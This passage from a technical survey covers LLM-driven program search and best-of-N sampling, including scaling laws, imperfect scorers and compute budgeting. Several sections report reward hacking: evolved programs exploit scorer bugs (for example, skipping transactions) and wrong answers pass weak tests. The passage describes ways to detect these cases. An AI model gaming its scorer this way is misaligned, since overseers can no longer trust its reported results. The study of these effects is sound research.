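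The best search method also depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.6, EvoX raised the median score by 46 points over the greedy method, while AdaEvolve lowered it by 5. GPT-5.4 scored above zero in every EvoX run but in only 3 of 11 AdaEvolve runs. The chance of improvement measured for one model and method may therefore not apply to another combination.

A study of mobile networks gives a more direct test of whether headroom predicts progress. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) evolved programs that divide radio capacity among services. They ran the search ten times from each of several starting programs, with 64 proposals per run. Runs that started from a 40-line program scoring 0.204 reached 0.564 on average, while runs that started from a 134-line program scoring 0.297 reached 0.394.

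A reference controller with perfect knowledge of the radio channel scored 1.056. The two searches started with similar gaps to that score, 0.85 and 0.76, but one closed 42% of its gap and the other 13%. The starting programs differed in length, structure and the knowledge they contained, so it isn't possible to tell from this experiment which difference mattered.

### When improvements happen in real runs

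Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, measured the chance of an improvement across 15 models, mostly from 2024, and eight tasks that included route planning, prompt writing and bin packing. Each search ran for 30 generations of up to ten candidates. Their breakthrough rate is the share of generations that raise the best score so far.

The breakthrough rate explained 20% of the variation in final scores, a model's score without search explained 10%, and the two together explained 25%. The link between breakthrough rate and final score is partly arithmetic, because all the models started a task from the same population and the total gain is the number of improving generations times the average gain in each. Since the rate alone explains only a fifth of the variation, the size of the improvements must also matter a great deal.

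Some models gained much more from search than others. Mistral-24B ranked seventh before the search and had the highest average score after it. DeepSeek-V3 led after the first generation and finished fifth.

Breakthroughs also became rarer as the searches went on. In a regression with a separate baseline for each model, breakthrough probability fell by a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard deviation increase in generation number. This is evidence against a constant chance of improvement, but it is compatible with any positive m and with a plateau. The regression left about four-fifths of the variation unexplained, even though it included measures of how novel and spread out the candidates were.

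Zhang and colleagues tested whether frequent small improvements cause better results by replacing some candidates in each generation with ones from a weaker refiner. This model had similar unaided ability but improved the programs it edited less often. Final scores fell steadily on route planning and bin packing, and less consistently on prompt writing. The weaker refiner may also have differed in other ways.

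The best score can still improve after a long flat stretch. In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026), most of the improvement came in the first five of 100 iterations in every planning domain. But in all but one domain the best program appeared at iteration 50 or later, and in two it appeared at iterations 90 and 99.

Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, report that a 7-billion-parameter model stopped improving on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle. Their searches used 6,000 attempts, so the flat part of the curve covers only about a fifth of a doubling in attempts, which is weak evidence of a permanent limit. Stronger evidence about the limit comes from training the model on its own search attempts. The curve then levelled off at a much higher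 score, so the original limit had come from the model.

*Mutation Without Variation* (2026) illustrates one way the chance can fall to zero. When a model repeatedly edited its own output, with no selection by score, the programs ended up alternating between two versions. A search that accepts only better programs could similarly get stuck if the model keeps proposing the same few edits.

### Hill Sampling

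Hill Sampling is one of the simplest refinement methods that build on their own progress. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) describes a search that starts from one program and asks the model for N independent edits of it. The search runs all N edited programs, and the best one replaces the current program if it scores at least as high. The next round then edits the current program. The search stores only that program and its score, so its state does not grow during the run.

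Beck and colleagues at Oracle tested N = 64 and N = 512 on three mathematical problems, using a different open-weight model for each. The first is to pack 26 circles into a square. The second is to find a set of whole numbers with many distinct differences but few distinct sums. The third, posed by Paul Erdős, is to find a function that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of its complement.

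The baselines included repeated sampling, which always edited the original program, and model noise, which added small random changes to the model's weights before each sample. Another baseline, evolution strategies, also shifted the weights toward the changes that had scored well.

Each method received 12,800 LLM calls on the circles, 38,400 on the sets and 5,120 on the Erdős problem. Hill Sampling therefore ran an eighth as many rounds with N = 512 as with N = 64. Every method puts a program in the prompt, so counting calls is fairer here than in a comparison with methods that write programs from scratch.

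Only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top score on the circles. On the Erdős problem, the version with N = 512 did best, although repeated sampling had a high average. All the methods performed about equally on the sets. Each result comes from three runs per method. For the circles and the Erdős problem, the researchers tuned each method's sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

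Updating the weights with evolution strategies often raised the average program score but lowered the best score. A search's progress depends on how likely a new program is to beat the best so far and by how much, and a higher average doesn't guarantee either.

The researchers also report their best results against those of AlphaEvolve.

| Problem | Hill Sampling | AlphaEvolve | LLM calls to best result | Hours |
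|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles (higher is better) | 2.6359831 | 2.6358628 | 7,168 | 4.6 |
| Sets (higher is better) | 1.1095 | 1.1584 | 1,024 | 1.2 |
| Erdős (lower is better) | 0.3808977 | 0.3809230 | 35,840 | 12 |

These runs are not part of the equal-budget comparison. The Erdős result took seven times as many calls as each method had there, and the programs could run for up to 20 seconds instead of the usual 5 or 10. The lead on the circles is only 0.005% over AlphaEvolve and less than a hundred-millionth over the best earlier published result, so hardly any room for improvement remains on that problem.

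Beck and colleagues then tried adding features to the search on the Erdős problem, including keeping several top programs, choosing diverse ones and showing the model its code's output. None gave a significant advantage. They conclude that a search should start with the simple method and add complexity only afterwards. Their evidence covers three problems that a program can score exactly, and almost all their tests of added features used just one of them.

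### What feedback changes

Feedback can affect a search by determining which program the model edits next or by adding information to the prompt. Hill Sampling uses scores to pick the program and gives the model little other feedback. In the headroom model, useful feedback makes improvements at a given score more likely or larger, or makes their probability fall more slowly as the score rises.

On the ARC-AGI puzzles, Pourcel and colleagues compared 6,000 independent samples with 3,000 samples followed by 3,000 refinements. The refinement prompts showed the model where its program had given the wrong output. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 5.6% of the puzzles with samples alone and 14.3% with refinement, and a 32-billion-parameter model went from 12.9% to 25.3%. The comparison keeps the number of attempts equal but not the number of tokens, and it can't separate the benefit of the error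 report from the benefit of starting from an earlier program.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the feedback more directly in *Code Evolution for Control*, using a simulated moon landing. With about 45 LLM calls, a method whose prompts included landing statistics, common causes of failure and hints about the task reached an average reward of 66.6. Two methods with simpler prompts reached 9.1 and 6.2. But the standard deviations over the five runs of each method were 34 to 56, so the lead is only about two standard errors. The hints also gave the LLM knowledge that a score could not have provided.

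More detail in the prompt doesn't always help. On the Erdős problem, results got worse when Beck and colleagues added the program's output to the prompt.

A scorer that gives no partial credit can leave a search with no guidance. Ellis and Castro included a problem that asks for a palindromic path through every open cell of a grid, and any path that breaks a rule scores zero. Their 286 runs produced more than 120,000 programs, all of which scored zero. Most used sensible search algorithms, but a path that covered 90% of the grid scored the same as one that covered none. Ellis and Castro suggest giving partial credit for the cells covered but have not tested this.

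### Averaging over runs before fitting

How far a single run strays from the average curve depends on the size of its improvements. In the model with a constant chance, a search with a 20% chance of removing a tenth of the headroom has the same average curve as one with a 4% chance of removing half of it, because both multiply the expected headroom by 0.98 at each call. But after 50 calls, 13% of runs of the second search have not improved at all, compared with almost none of the first.

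In the van example, the standard deviation across runs after 100 calls is 1.4 points for the frequent improvements and 4.3 points for the rare ones. The average of three runs has a standard error of 0.8 and 2.5 points, respectively. Oved and colleagues point out that researchers usually run a method once and sometimes up to three times. Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, add that for most systems researchers report only the best of many runs, which hides the spread.

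Averaging can also change the shape of the curve. If each run's headroom decays exponentially but at its own rate, the average decays more slowly than an exponential, because the slow runs account for a growing share of the remaining headroom. Varied problem difficulty has the same effect on pass@k. A power law in the average can therefore come from a falling chance of improvement within each run, or from differences between runs. Where final scores form separate clusters, as in the polyomino searches, fitting each cluster separately and estimating how often a run lands in each works better.

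### Estimating the chance and size from a log

The estimate is based on the running best before each call in every run and how much the call raised it, if at all. Calls that crash count as no improvement. Grouping the calls by running best then shows how the chance and size of an improvement change as the running best rises.

The table summarises an invented log of 20 van searches. Each search uses 200 calls, starts at 60% and has an assumed ceiling of 85%.

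| Running best before the call | Average headroom | Calls | Improvements | Chance | Average size | Gain per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 70 | 20 | 500 | 100 | 20% | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| 70 to 75 | 12.5 | 800 | 80 | 10% | 1.25 | 0.125 |
| Above 75 | 7.5 | 2,700 | 135 | 5% | 0.6 | 0.03 |

Each improvement removes 10%, 10% and 8% of the headroom in the three rows, so c is roughly constant at about 0.1. The chance of an improvement falls by a factor of four as the headroom falls from 20 to 7.5, which gives m = ln 4 / ln(20/7.5) ≈ 1.4. The headroom should then shrink roughly like $t^{-0.7}$.

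These values depend on the assumed ceiling, which nobody can observe directly. With a ceiling of 100%, the same log gives m ≈ 3.1, and c falls from 6% to 3%. The 20 runs end at about 79% on average. A power law fitted to the gains per call in the top and bottom rows predicts about 83.5% after 2,000 calls if the ceiling is 85%, and 86.7% if it is 100%. The falling c is a reason to doubt the 100% ceiling only if the model is right.

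The precision of the estimates depends on the number of improvements rather than the number of calls. With 135 improvements, the chance in the bottom row has a standard error of about 9% of its value, if improvements are independent. A single run would have about seven improvements in that row and an error of nearly 40%. Since runs differ, the error bars should again come from resampling whole runs.

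Studies also define improvement in different ways. *MadEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for cosmology, counts an edit as an improvement if it beats the program it started from. Across four applications, 13% to 30% of all edits, including failed ones in the total, met this definition. A program that beats the best score so far must also beat its parent, so these figures are upper limits on the chance that an edit raises the best score.

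Rates per round need to be converted to rates per call too. If each edit has a 0.2% chance of an improvement, a Hill Sampling round of 64 edits succeeds 12% of the time and a round of 512 succeeds 64% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also report their breakthrough rates per generation, not per call.

A flat stretch at the end of a log gives only an upper limit on the chance that each call improves the best score, just as a string of failures does for a pass-or-fail problem. Fifty calls without an improvement make a chance above 6% unlikely, but they are compatible with a 2% chance, at which the next improvement would take about 50 more calls on average.

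## When the scorer is imperfect

The formulas so far use the logged scores as if they were accurate. When a scorer makes mistakes, the highest-scoring attempt may be a good answer or one that the scorer overrates, and more attempts make both kinds more likely to appear. The measured curve keeps rising either way, but the true quality of the chosen answers may rise more slowly, stay flat or fall.

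### The winner's curse

Suppose the true quality of programs for the van task is normally distributed with a mean of 66 and a standard deviation of 5. The scorer tests each program on one random batch of parcels, which adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 5. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of 7.1. The program with the highest score usually had an easy batch as well as a good loading strategy, so on average its true quality is lower than its score, an effect called the winner's curse.

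The size of the shortfall follows from a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove for normal scores. If μ is the mean, s the standard deviation of true quality and e that of the error, a program with measured score m has an expected true quality of

$$\mu + (m-\mu)\,\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

Here the fraction is one half, so only half of any measured gain is real. The table also shows a scorer that has no random error but does have one bug. One program in 1,000 exploits the bug to score 95 while loading nothing.

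| N | Perfect scorer | Noisy scorer: measured best | Noisy scorer: true quality | Scorer with a bug: measured best | Scorer with a bug: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.7 | 76.9 | 71.4 | 73.9 | 73.0 |
| 100 | 78.5 | 83.7 | 74.9 | 80.1 | 71.1 |
| 1,000 | 82.2 | 88.9 | 77.5 | 90.3 | 30.2 |

With the noisy scorer, the best score overstates true quality by 5.4 points at N = 10 and 11.5 at N = 1,000, but more attempts still help. With the bug, true quality falls sharply, because 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one exploit. The transaction-scheduling exploit worked the same way.

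For the noisy scorer, the true gain over a single attempt is 71% of the perfect scorer's gain at every N, matching the 0.71 correlation between measured and true scores. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, derive this proportionality and use it to forecast curves. Each of their tasks was to pick, from up to 30 candidates, the text closest to what a particular user had written. A reward model trained on all users' data did no better than random choice at picking titles for scholarly papers, because its scores were negatively correlated with true quality on 46% of the queries. Forecasts built from measured correlations came within 3% of the observed curves on all five tasks.

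Correlation with true quality is a poor guide when the scorer's errors are concentrated at the top. In the table's example, the buggy scorer has a correlation of 0.84, higher than the noisy scorer's.

### Laws for reward models

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published the first scaling laws for this effect. Measuring it requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and human ratings would have been expensive. They instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by the large model. They then kept the best of n answers according to a small model and recorded the large model's score for that answer.

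The true score R, measured relative to the average answer, followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where α and β are fitted constants. The quantity d² is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far picking the best of n shifts the distribution of answers away from the model's usual one. The α term grows roughly like √(ln n), as the best of n normal scores does, and the β term is a penalty that grows like ln n. The true score therefore peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is four times β, the peak comes at about 150 answers.

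The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit at n = 60,000, which is a stronger test than most fitted curves get. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their curves turned down later. Using a larger model to write the answers barely moved the peak, although they compared only two sizes.

Independent normal noise cannot explain the downturn, because under the winner's curse formula, expected true quality always rises with the measured score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They also warn that their laws may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the scorer, which theirs could not.

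When reinforcement learning trains the model against the scorer, the penalty is βd ln d instead of βd². *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the βd ln d form also fits methods that train a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### How the peak grows with preference data

Gao and colleagues found that training the reward model on more comparisons helped, but could not find a clean law for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposed one, in which the peak true reward grows like √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons.

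Their theoretical argument treats answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers and gives no information about the rest. The most anyone can do with the data is pick the best of the answers it covers, and the best of 2M normal draws lies about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the mean. If only a fraction p of the answers are relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

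$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$$

The gain is also at most σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence allowed for the selection method. Aouad and colleagues construct a set of comparisons whose gain comes within a factor of about √2 of these limits when K and M are large. Since K is about ln N − 1 for best-of-N, their bounds suggest increasing N as a power of M, with an exponent between one half and one.

They tested the law by treating the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and training reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained model, they took the highest true reward reached at any N up to 8,192, averaged over 128 new prompts. The table compares four two-parameter curves fitted to the ten results for the smallest model. About a third of the noisy labels differed from the clean ones.

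| Peak reward grows in proportion to | R², clean labels | R², noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| ln M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The data clearly rule out growth like M or √M, but they barely separate √(ln M) from ln M. With noisy labels, ln M fits slightly better. With clean labels, √(ln M) fits better for the two larger reward models, by a statistically significant margin. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million would add 59% of the rise seen between 600 and 300,000 under √(ln M), and 74% under ln M. Each prompt had 300 comparisons throughout, so M grew only through more prompts. A dataset with more comparisons on the same prompts might follow a different curve.

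### False positives from unit tests

The same problem affects pass-or-fail scorers. Coding benchmarks usually accept a program if it passes a set of unit tests, so a wrong program can pass if the tests miss its mistake. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often this happens by taking programs that passed the original tests of two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and running them on much larger hidden test suites.

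Weaker models produced more of these false positives. If a model keeps trying until a program passes, the chance that the accepted program is correct equals the share of its passing programs that are correct, and more attempts don't raise that share. Several models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, however many attempts they had.

False positives also become more common as the number of attempts K grows, because the model solves the easy problems early and the later passes come from hard ones. In an invented benchmark, 70% of problems are easy, and on these 60% of attempts are correct and 1% are wrong but pass. The other 30% are hard, and on these 1% of attempts are correct and 3% are wrong but pass. The last column counts a correct program as +1, a false positive as −4 and no program as 0.

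| K | Pass the tests | Correct | Wrong but passing | Average value per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.9% | 42.3% | 1.6% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 69.3% | 65.6% | 3.7% | 0.51 |
| 10 | 80.1% | 71.4% | 8.7% | 0.37 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 76.2% | 23.3% | −0.17 |

Stroebl and colleagues found that, at this cost ratio, the best number of attempts (K) was 5 or less for all four models whose curves they compared, even with free compute. Judging by the test results alone, a hundred attempts would seem to solve nearly everything. When false positives carried a small penalty, the best K was much higher for some model families, and the researchers could not explain why.

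These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current models may well produce fewer false positives on such short exercises. The argument about the limit still holds for any test suite that wrong programs can pass. But it assumes that every passing program is equally acceptable, so it doesn't cover scorers that rank answers.

### Correct and incorrect tails

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (October 2026) analyzed a scorer that ranks answers to problems with a definite right answer. If a share p of a model's answers are correct, n attempts give about np correct answers and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. Best-of-N succeeds only if the highest score among the correct answers beats the highest score among the incorrect ones. For large n, this depends on the upper tails of the two score distributions, which extreme value theory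 describes.

Suppose both distributions are normal, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ for correct and wrong answers.

- Accuracy eventually approaches 100% if the correct scores are more spread out ($\sigma_c > \sigma_w$), or if the spreads are equal and the correct scores have the higher mean.
- Accuracy eventually falls towards zero if the wrong scores are more spread out ($\sigma_w > \sigma_c$), even when the correct scores have the higher mean.

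Accuracy at small n depends on the averages. It rises from one attempt to two if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. So when correct answers have the higher mean and wrong ones the larger spread, accuracy first rises and then falls. Setting the approximate best scores equal, $\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\ln n} = \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\ln n}$, gives the turning point:

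$$n^* = e^{g^2/2}, \qquad g = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

The turning point n* is very sensitive to the difference in spreads. Based on average score statistics that Yano and colleagues report for several reward models, n* is about 20 when a reward model called RAMO scores Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to grade-school word problems, and roughly 300 when a Skywork model with 1.7 billion parameters scores them. When the same Skywork model graded Pythia-12B's answers to competition mathematics, the two spreads were nearly equal, and n* was larger than any possible budget.

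Even when accuracy approaches 100%, it does so much more slowly than with a perfect scorer. The chance of choosing a wrong answer falls roughly as $n^{1 - (\sigma_c/\sigma_w)^2}$ instead of exponentially in $n$.

### Testing the tails on real answers

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on the logs from *Large Language Monkeys*, which contain 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. They scored every answer with six reward models. Correct answers scored higher on average in 89% of cases, and in 71% the wrong answers also had the larger variance, which is the condition for an eventual downturn.

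Average accuracy still rose with the number of attempts, from 32.6% at 32 answers to 37.3% at 8,192 with the Skywork 1.7B model. But on the problems that the researchers classed as showing reward hacking, it was 15.8% at 32 answers, 16.3% at 256 and 3.7% at 8,192. A benchmark average can therefore hide a decline on a large group of problems. The 3.7% figure is less informative than it looks because it depends largely on one answer per problem. A sample of 8,192 from a pool of 10,000 usually includes the pool's top-scoring answer.

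The assumption that scores are normally distributed is also rough. For Pythia-12B's answers to competition mathematics, graded by the same Skywork model, a normal curve passed a standard goodness-of-fit test for 45% of the correct-answer distributions and 23% of the wrong-answer ones. A skewed normal curve passed for 65% and 43%, respectively.

Their stopping rule needs no correct answers to compare with:

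1. Draw at least 32 answers and score them.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal curves to the scores, and treat the one with the higher mean as the correct answers.
3. If the lower curve has the larger spread, calculate n*.
4. Stop once the number of answers reaches n*, and return the highest-scoring answer so far. Otherwise, continue to the planned budget.

The rule's main benefit in these tests was saving compute. At a planned budget of 8,192 answers, it saved 28% of the answers with the Skywork 1.7B model and left overall accuracy unchanged at 37.3%. On the reward-hacking problems, it raised accuracy from 3.7% to 7.9%, which only partly reversed the damage. It slightly lowered overall accuracy at some intermediate budgets.

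The rule goes wrong when wrong answers have a higher average score but a smaller spread than correct ones, because accuracy would then recover at large n. This happened in 1.4% of cases. Requiring the two averages to differ by at least one point reduces that to 0.4%, but the rule can then be used in only 57% of cases instead of 71%.

### Choosing without a scorer

Many tasks have no scorer. The usual substitute is a majority vote (strictly, a plurality vote), which returns the most common answer. As the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, more attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong. The accuracy of voting is therefore limited to the share of problems where the model's most common answer is correct, however many attempts it makes.

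Bay and Yearick measured this ceiling. In 256 attempts, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 88% of 500 competition problems, but voting chose the correct answer on only 45% and stopped improving after about 64 attempts. On grade-school problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 100%, and voting was right on 87%. The smaller model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the 500 competition problems, but voting did better than that because wrong answers are scattered, so the correct answer can win without a majority.

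Even when the most common answer is correct, voting can take many samples to find it. Let D be the probability of the correct answer minus that of its nearest rival. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, prove that voting needs on the order of 1/D² samples, while best-of-n needs on the order of 1/D if its scorer ranks the correct answer highest. In n samples, the correct answer leads by nD votes on average, but the random variation in that lead grows like √n, so the vote is reliable only when n is large compared with 1/D². Best-of-n with such a scorer succeeds if the correct answer appears even once, and each sample is correct with probability at least D.

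Suppose the correct answer has probability 30%, its rival has 20%, and the other answers are rare. By a normal approximation, voting needs about 130 samples for a 95% chance that the correct answer beats its rival, while a perfect scorer needs only 9. If the rival has 29%, voting needs about 16,000 samples, and the scorer still needs 9. The scorer needs on the order of 1/D samples only in the worst case, because its requirement depends on how often the correct answer appears. Both results assume that the correct answer is the most common one.

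Asking a model to judge the answers puts performance somewhere between the voting ceiling and coverage, depending on how well the judge ranks them. Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation ρ, their votes are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, and never more than 1/ρ. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement of nine different judge models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about two.

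The same formula applies to estimating a benchmark score, because attempts at the same problem share its difficulty and are therefore correlated. In the logs that Bay and Yearick analysed, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61, so 10,000 attempts at each problem estimate the benchmark average about as precisely as two independent observations per problem would. This correlation does not limit the accuracy of one model's vote, since repeated attempts are almost independent once the problem is fixed.

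### Checking a curve against true quality

**Rescoring the winners on fresh data** requires setting aside parcels or tests before the search starts that the scorer never uses. It should cover every program that set a new running best, not just the final one. Under independent sampling this adds little work, since 200 attempts set only about six records. In the noisy van example, the winner of 1,000 attempts would average about 77.5 on a fresh batch, instead of 88.9. If the fresh scores are used to choose among several finalists, the chosen program needs a third batch for its reported score, or the winner's curse returns on a smaller scale.

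Fresh data removes the effect of luck, but not of an exploit that works on any data. A program that skips half the parcels will do so on a new batch too. Inspecting the top-scoring attempts can reveal such exploits. Stroebl and colleagues read ten false positives by hand and found logical errors, unhandled edge cases and programs too slow for large inputs. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

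You can plot both the true and the measured score from one log using the exact expected-best formula. The measured curve uses the candidates sorted by measured score and weighted as before. The true curve keeps the same order and weights but replaces each measured score with the candidate's true score. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both used this estimator. Only the top candidates need careful checking. With 1,000 logged candidates, the top 50 carry more than 99% of the weight at N = 100 and almost all of it at larger N.

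Each value of N then gives one point, with the measured score on the horizontal axis and the true score on the vertical axis. A perfect scorer puts the points on the diagonal. Independent normal noise gives a straight line with a slope below 1 (one half in the van example), and multiplying the measured gains by that slope estimates the true gains. If the line flattens or turns down, no fixed correction will work, and a formula fitted to the measured scores should not be extended past the bend.

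## Dividing a fixed budget between attempts, depth and model size

The compute-optimal frontier is the upper edge of the curves for all the ways of spending a budget B:

$$V^*(B) = \max_{\pi\,:\,\text{cost}(\pi)\,\le\,B} V_\pi$$

Here π is a plan, a choice of model, number of runs and number of steps per run, and $V_\pi$ is the expected best score under that plan. The frontier never falls as B grows, because a plan doesn't have to use the whole budget.

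The rule for reaching the frontier is to put the next token where it raises the expected score most. At the best division, every use that receives tokens would gain the same amount from one more token, because otherwise moving tokens from a worse use to a better one would raise the score. The rule also applies across problems. On the Beta(0.5, 4.5) benchmark, a call has a 10% chance of solving a fresh problem but a 3.3% chance of solving one with ten failed attempts.

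The rule can mislead when gains don't shrink steadily. A new run can't raise the best score until it overtakes the existing ones, so its first token always appears useless. The fair comparison is between whole blocks of compute, such as 100 more steps of the current run against 100 steps of a new one.

### More runs or longer runs

Suppose a run's mean score after t steps is 1 − 0.5/(1 + 0.05t), where 1 is the best published result, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03. If this variation is normally distributed, the expected best score of k runs is the mean plus 0.03 times the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. The table shows four ways to divide 400 steps. The last column shows the results if every run stops improving at step 40.

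| Runs × steps | Runs keep improving | Runs stop improving at step 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 400 | 0.976 | 0.833 |
| 4 × 100 | 0.948 | 0.864 |
| 10 × 40 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| 20 × 20 | 0.806 | 0.806 |

One long run is best if runs keep improving, and ten short runs are best if they stall. Comparing the score gained per step leads to the same choice. With four runs of 100 steps that are still improving, the gain per step is 0.00017 from extending every run by one step and 0.00004 from adding a fifth run of 100 steps. Once runs plateau, only new runs raise the score.

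The best division also changes with the budget, even when no run stalls. In this example, a single run is best up to about 530 steps. With a larger budget, two runs of half the length score higher, because adding a second run gains 0.017 and doubling the length of one run gains less. With 800 steps, two runs of 400 reach 0.993 and one run of 800 reaches 0.988.

### The grid of 40 runs by 200 steps

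In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a budget between runs and steps in real searches. As in their token study, they ran each of three methods 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 steps per run. Each cell below gives the best runs × steps, first with about 800 proposals and then with the full 8,000.

| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
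| PRISM | 4 × 196 → 32 × 60 | 36 × 22 → 32 × 171 | 7 × 115 → 40 × 136 |
| Cloudcast | 6 × 134 → 40 × 134 | 5 × 162 → 40 × 158 | 7 × 114 → 40 × 83 |
| Transactions | 4 × 198 → 40 × 158 | 13 × 60 → 40 × 159 | 19 × 40 → 38 × 40 |

On PRISM with 800 proposals, EvoX did best with four long runs and OpenEvolve with 36 short ones, so the best way to divide the budget depended on the method.

With a budget of 8,000 proposals, 40 runs of 200 steps always tie for first place, because more runs or steps can't lower an expected best score. The splits listed for this budget therefore show where adding runs or steps stopped helping. In the logged runs, EvoX stopped improving on PRISM after 60 steps. Most of the listed splits are at or near the grid's limit of 40 runs, so a wider grid might have favoured more runs.

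The 40-step depth for AdaEvolve on transactions is weaker evidence because this grid still includes the schedules that cheated by skipping nearly all the transactions. The 40 steps mostly reflect how early that cheat appeared.

The ranking of the methods also changed with the number of runs, at full depth:

| Task | Method | One run | Forty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast (× 10⁻³) | EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |
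| | OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| | AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| Heilbronn (× 10⁻²) | EvoX | 2.955 | 3.523 |
| | OpenEvolve | 2.931 | 3.388 |
| | AdaEvolve | 3.039 | 3.498 |

On Cloudcast, EvoX went from last to first, though the false-price exploit may account for part of that jump. The leading method also changed on Heilbronn, where the audit found no exploits, but EvoX's final margin over AdaEvolve was only 0.7%. Each forty-run figure is the best of forty results, so another forty runs could easily produce a different order. The grid is good evidence that a ranking from one run is unreliable, but weaker evidence about which method is best.

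Oved and colleagues say that predicting the best split without first exploring the grid is an open question. This is a serious practical limit, because a full grid takes ten times as much compute as the 800-proposal search it is meant to improve. A pilot of ten logged runs can substitute for the grid with less compute. It gives the mean curve and estimates the spread between runs to within about a quarter, which is enough for the comparison in the worked example, but it can't show a plateau that begins after the pilot ends.

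### Width inside a single run

A single run can also search widely by generating many edits of the current program at each step. Xing and colleagues tested this with five small open models, splitting up to 512 calls into T generations of N edits each. Each generation started from the best program so far. Using one generation is plain best-of-N, and using one edit per generation is purely sequential refinement.

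They fitted a formula to the headroom, 1 − V, where a score of 1 matches the best published result:

$$\ln(1-V) = \beta_0 + a\ln T + b\ln N + c\,\ln T\,\ln N$$

The budget alone explained about three quarters of the variation in the logarithm of the headroom. Including how the search divided the budget raised that to between 75% and 92%, so in these tests the amount of compute mattered more than the split.

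The coefficient c determines where the best split lies. If it is negative, setting the derivative to zero at a fixed budget C = TN gives

$$\ln T^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln C + \frac{a-b}{2c}$$

One task was to place 16 points so that the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance between any two is as small as possible. For a budget of 512 calls, the fitted formula predicts that the 8-billion-parameter model does best with about 15 generations of 33 edits, and the 14-billion-parameter model with about 56 generations of 9. On circle packing, c was close to zero and many ways of splitting the budget did almost equally well.

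Xing and colleagues suggest that width matters most when a model rarely proposes the right kind of algorithm, because with more parallel edits, at least one is more likely to start from a good idea. They call the fit a descriptive summary and haven't tested whether the same form fits new tasks.

### Letting the results steer the search

A search can decide after each model call how to use the next one, rather than fixing the split in advance. This applies the marginal rule using estimated gains instead of known ones. A common method, Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution for the score each option might produce, draws one random value from each distribution, and takes the option with the highest draw. An option with few trials has a wide distribution, so it is still chosen sometimes.

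Xing and colleagues used Thompson sampling to divide 512 calls among ten parallel runs. On the Heilbronn problem with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average score was 0.68 for one sequential search, 0.72 when calls were assigned to the ten runs at random, and 0.87 with Thompson sampling. The standard error of the 0.87 average is 0.17, so the gain is uncertain. On the point-placing task with the same model, random assignment did slightly better than Thompson sampling (0.970 against 0.960). On some tasks, much of the benefit came from having ten runs instead of one.

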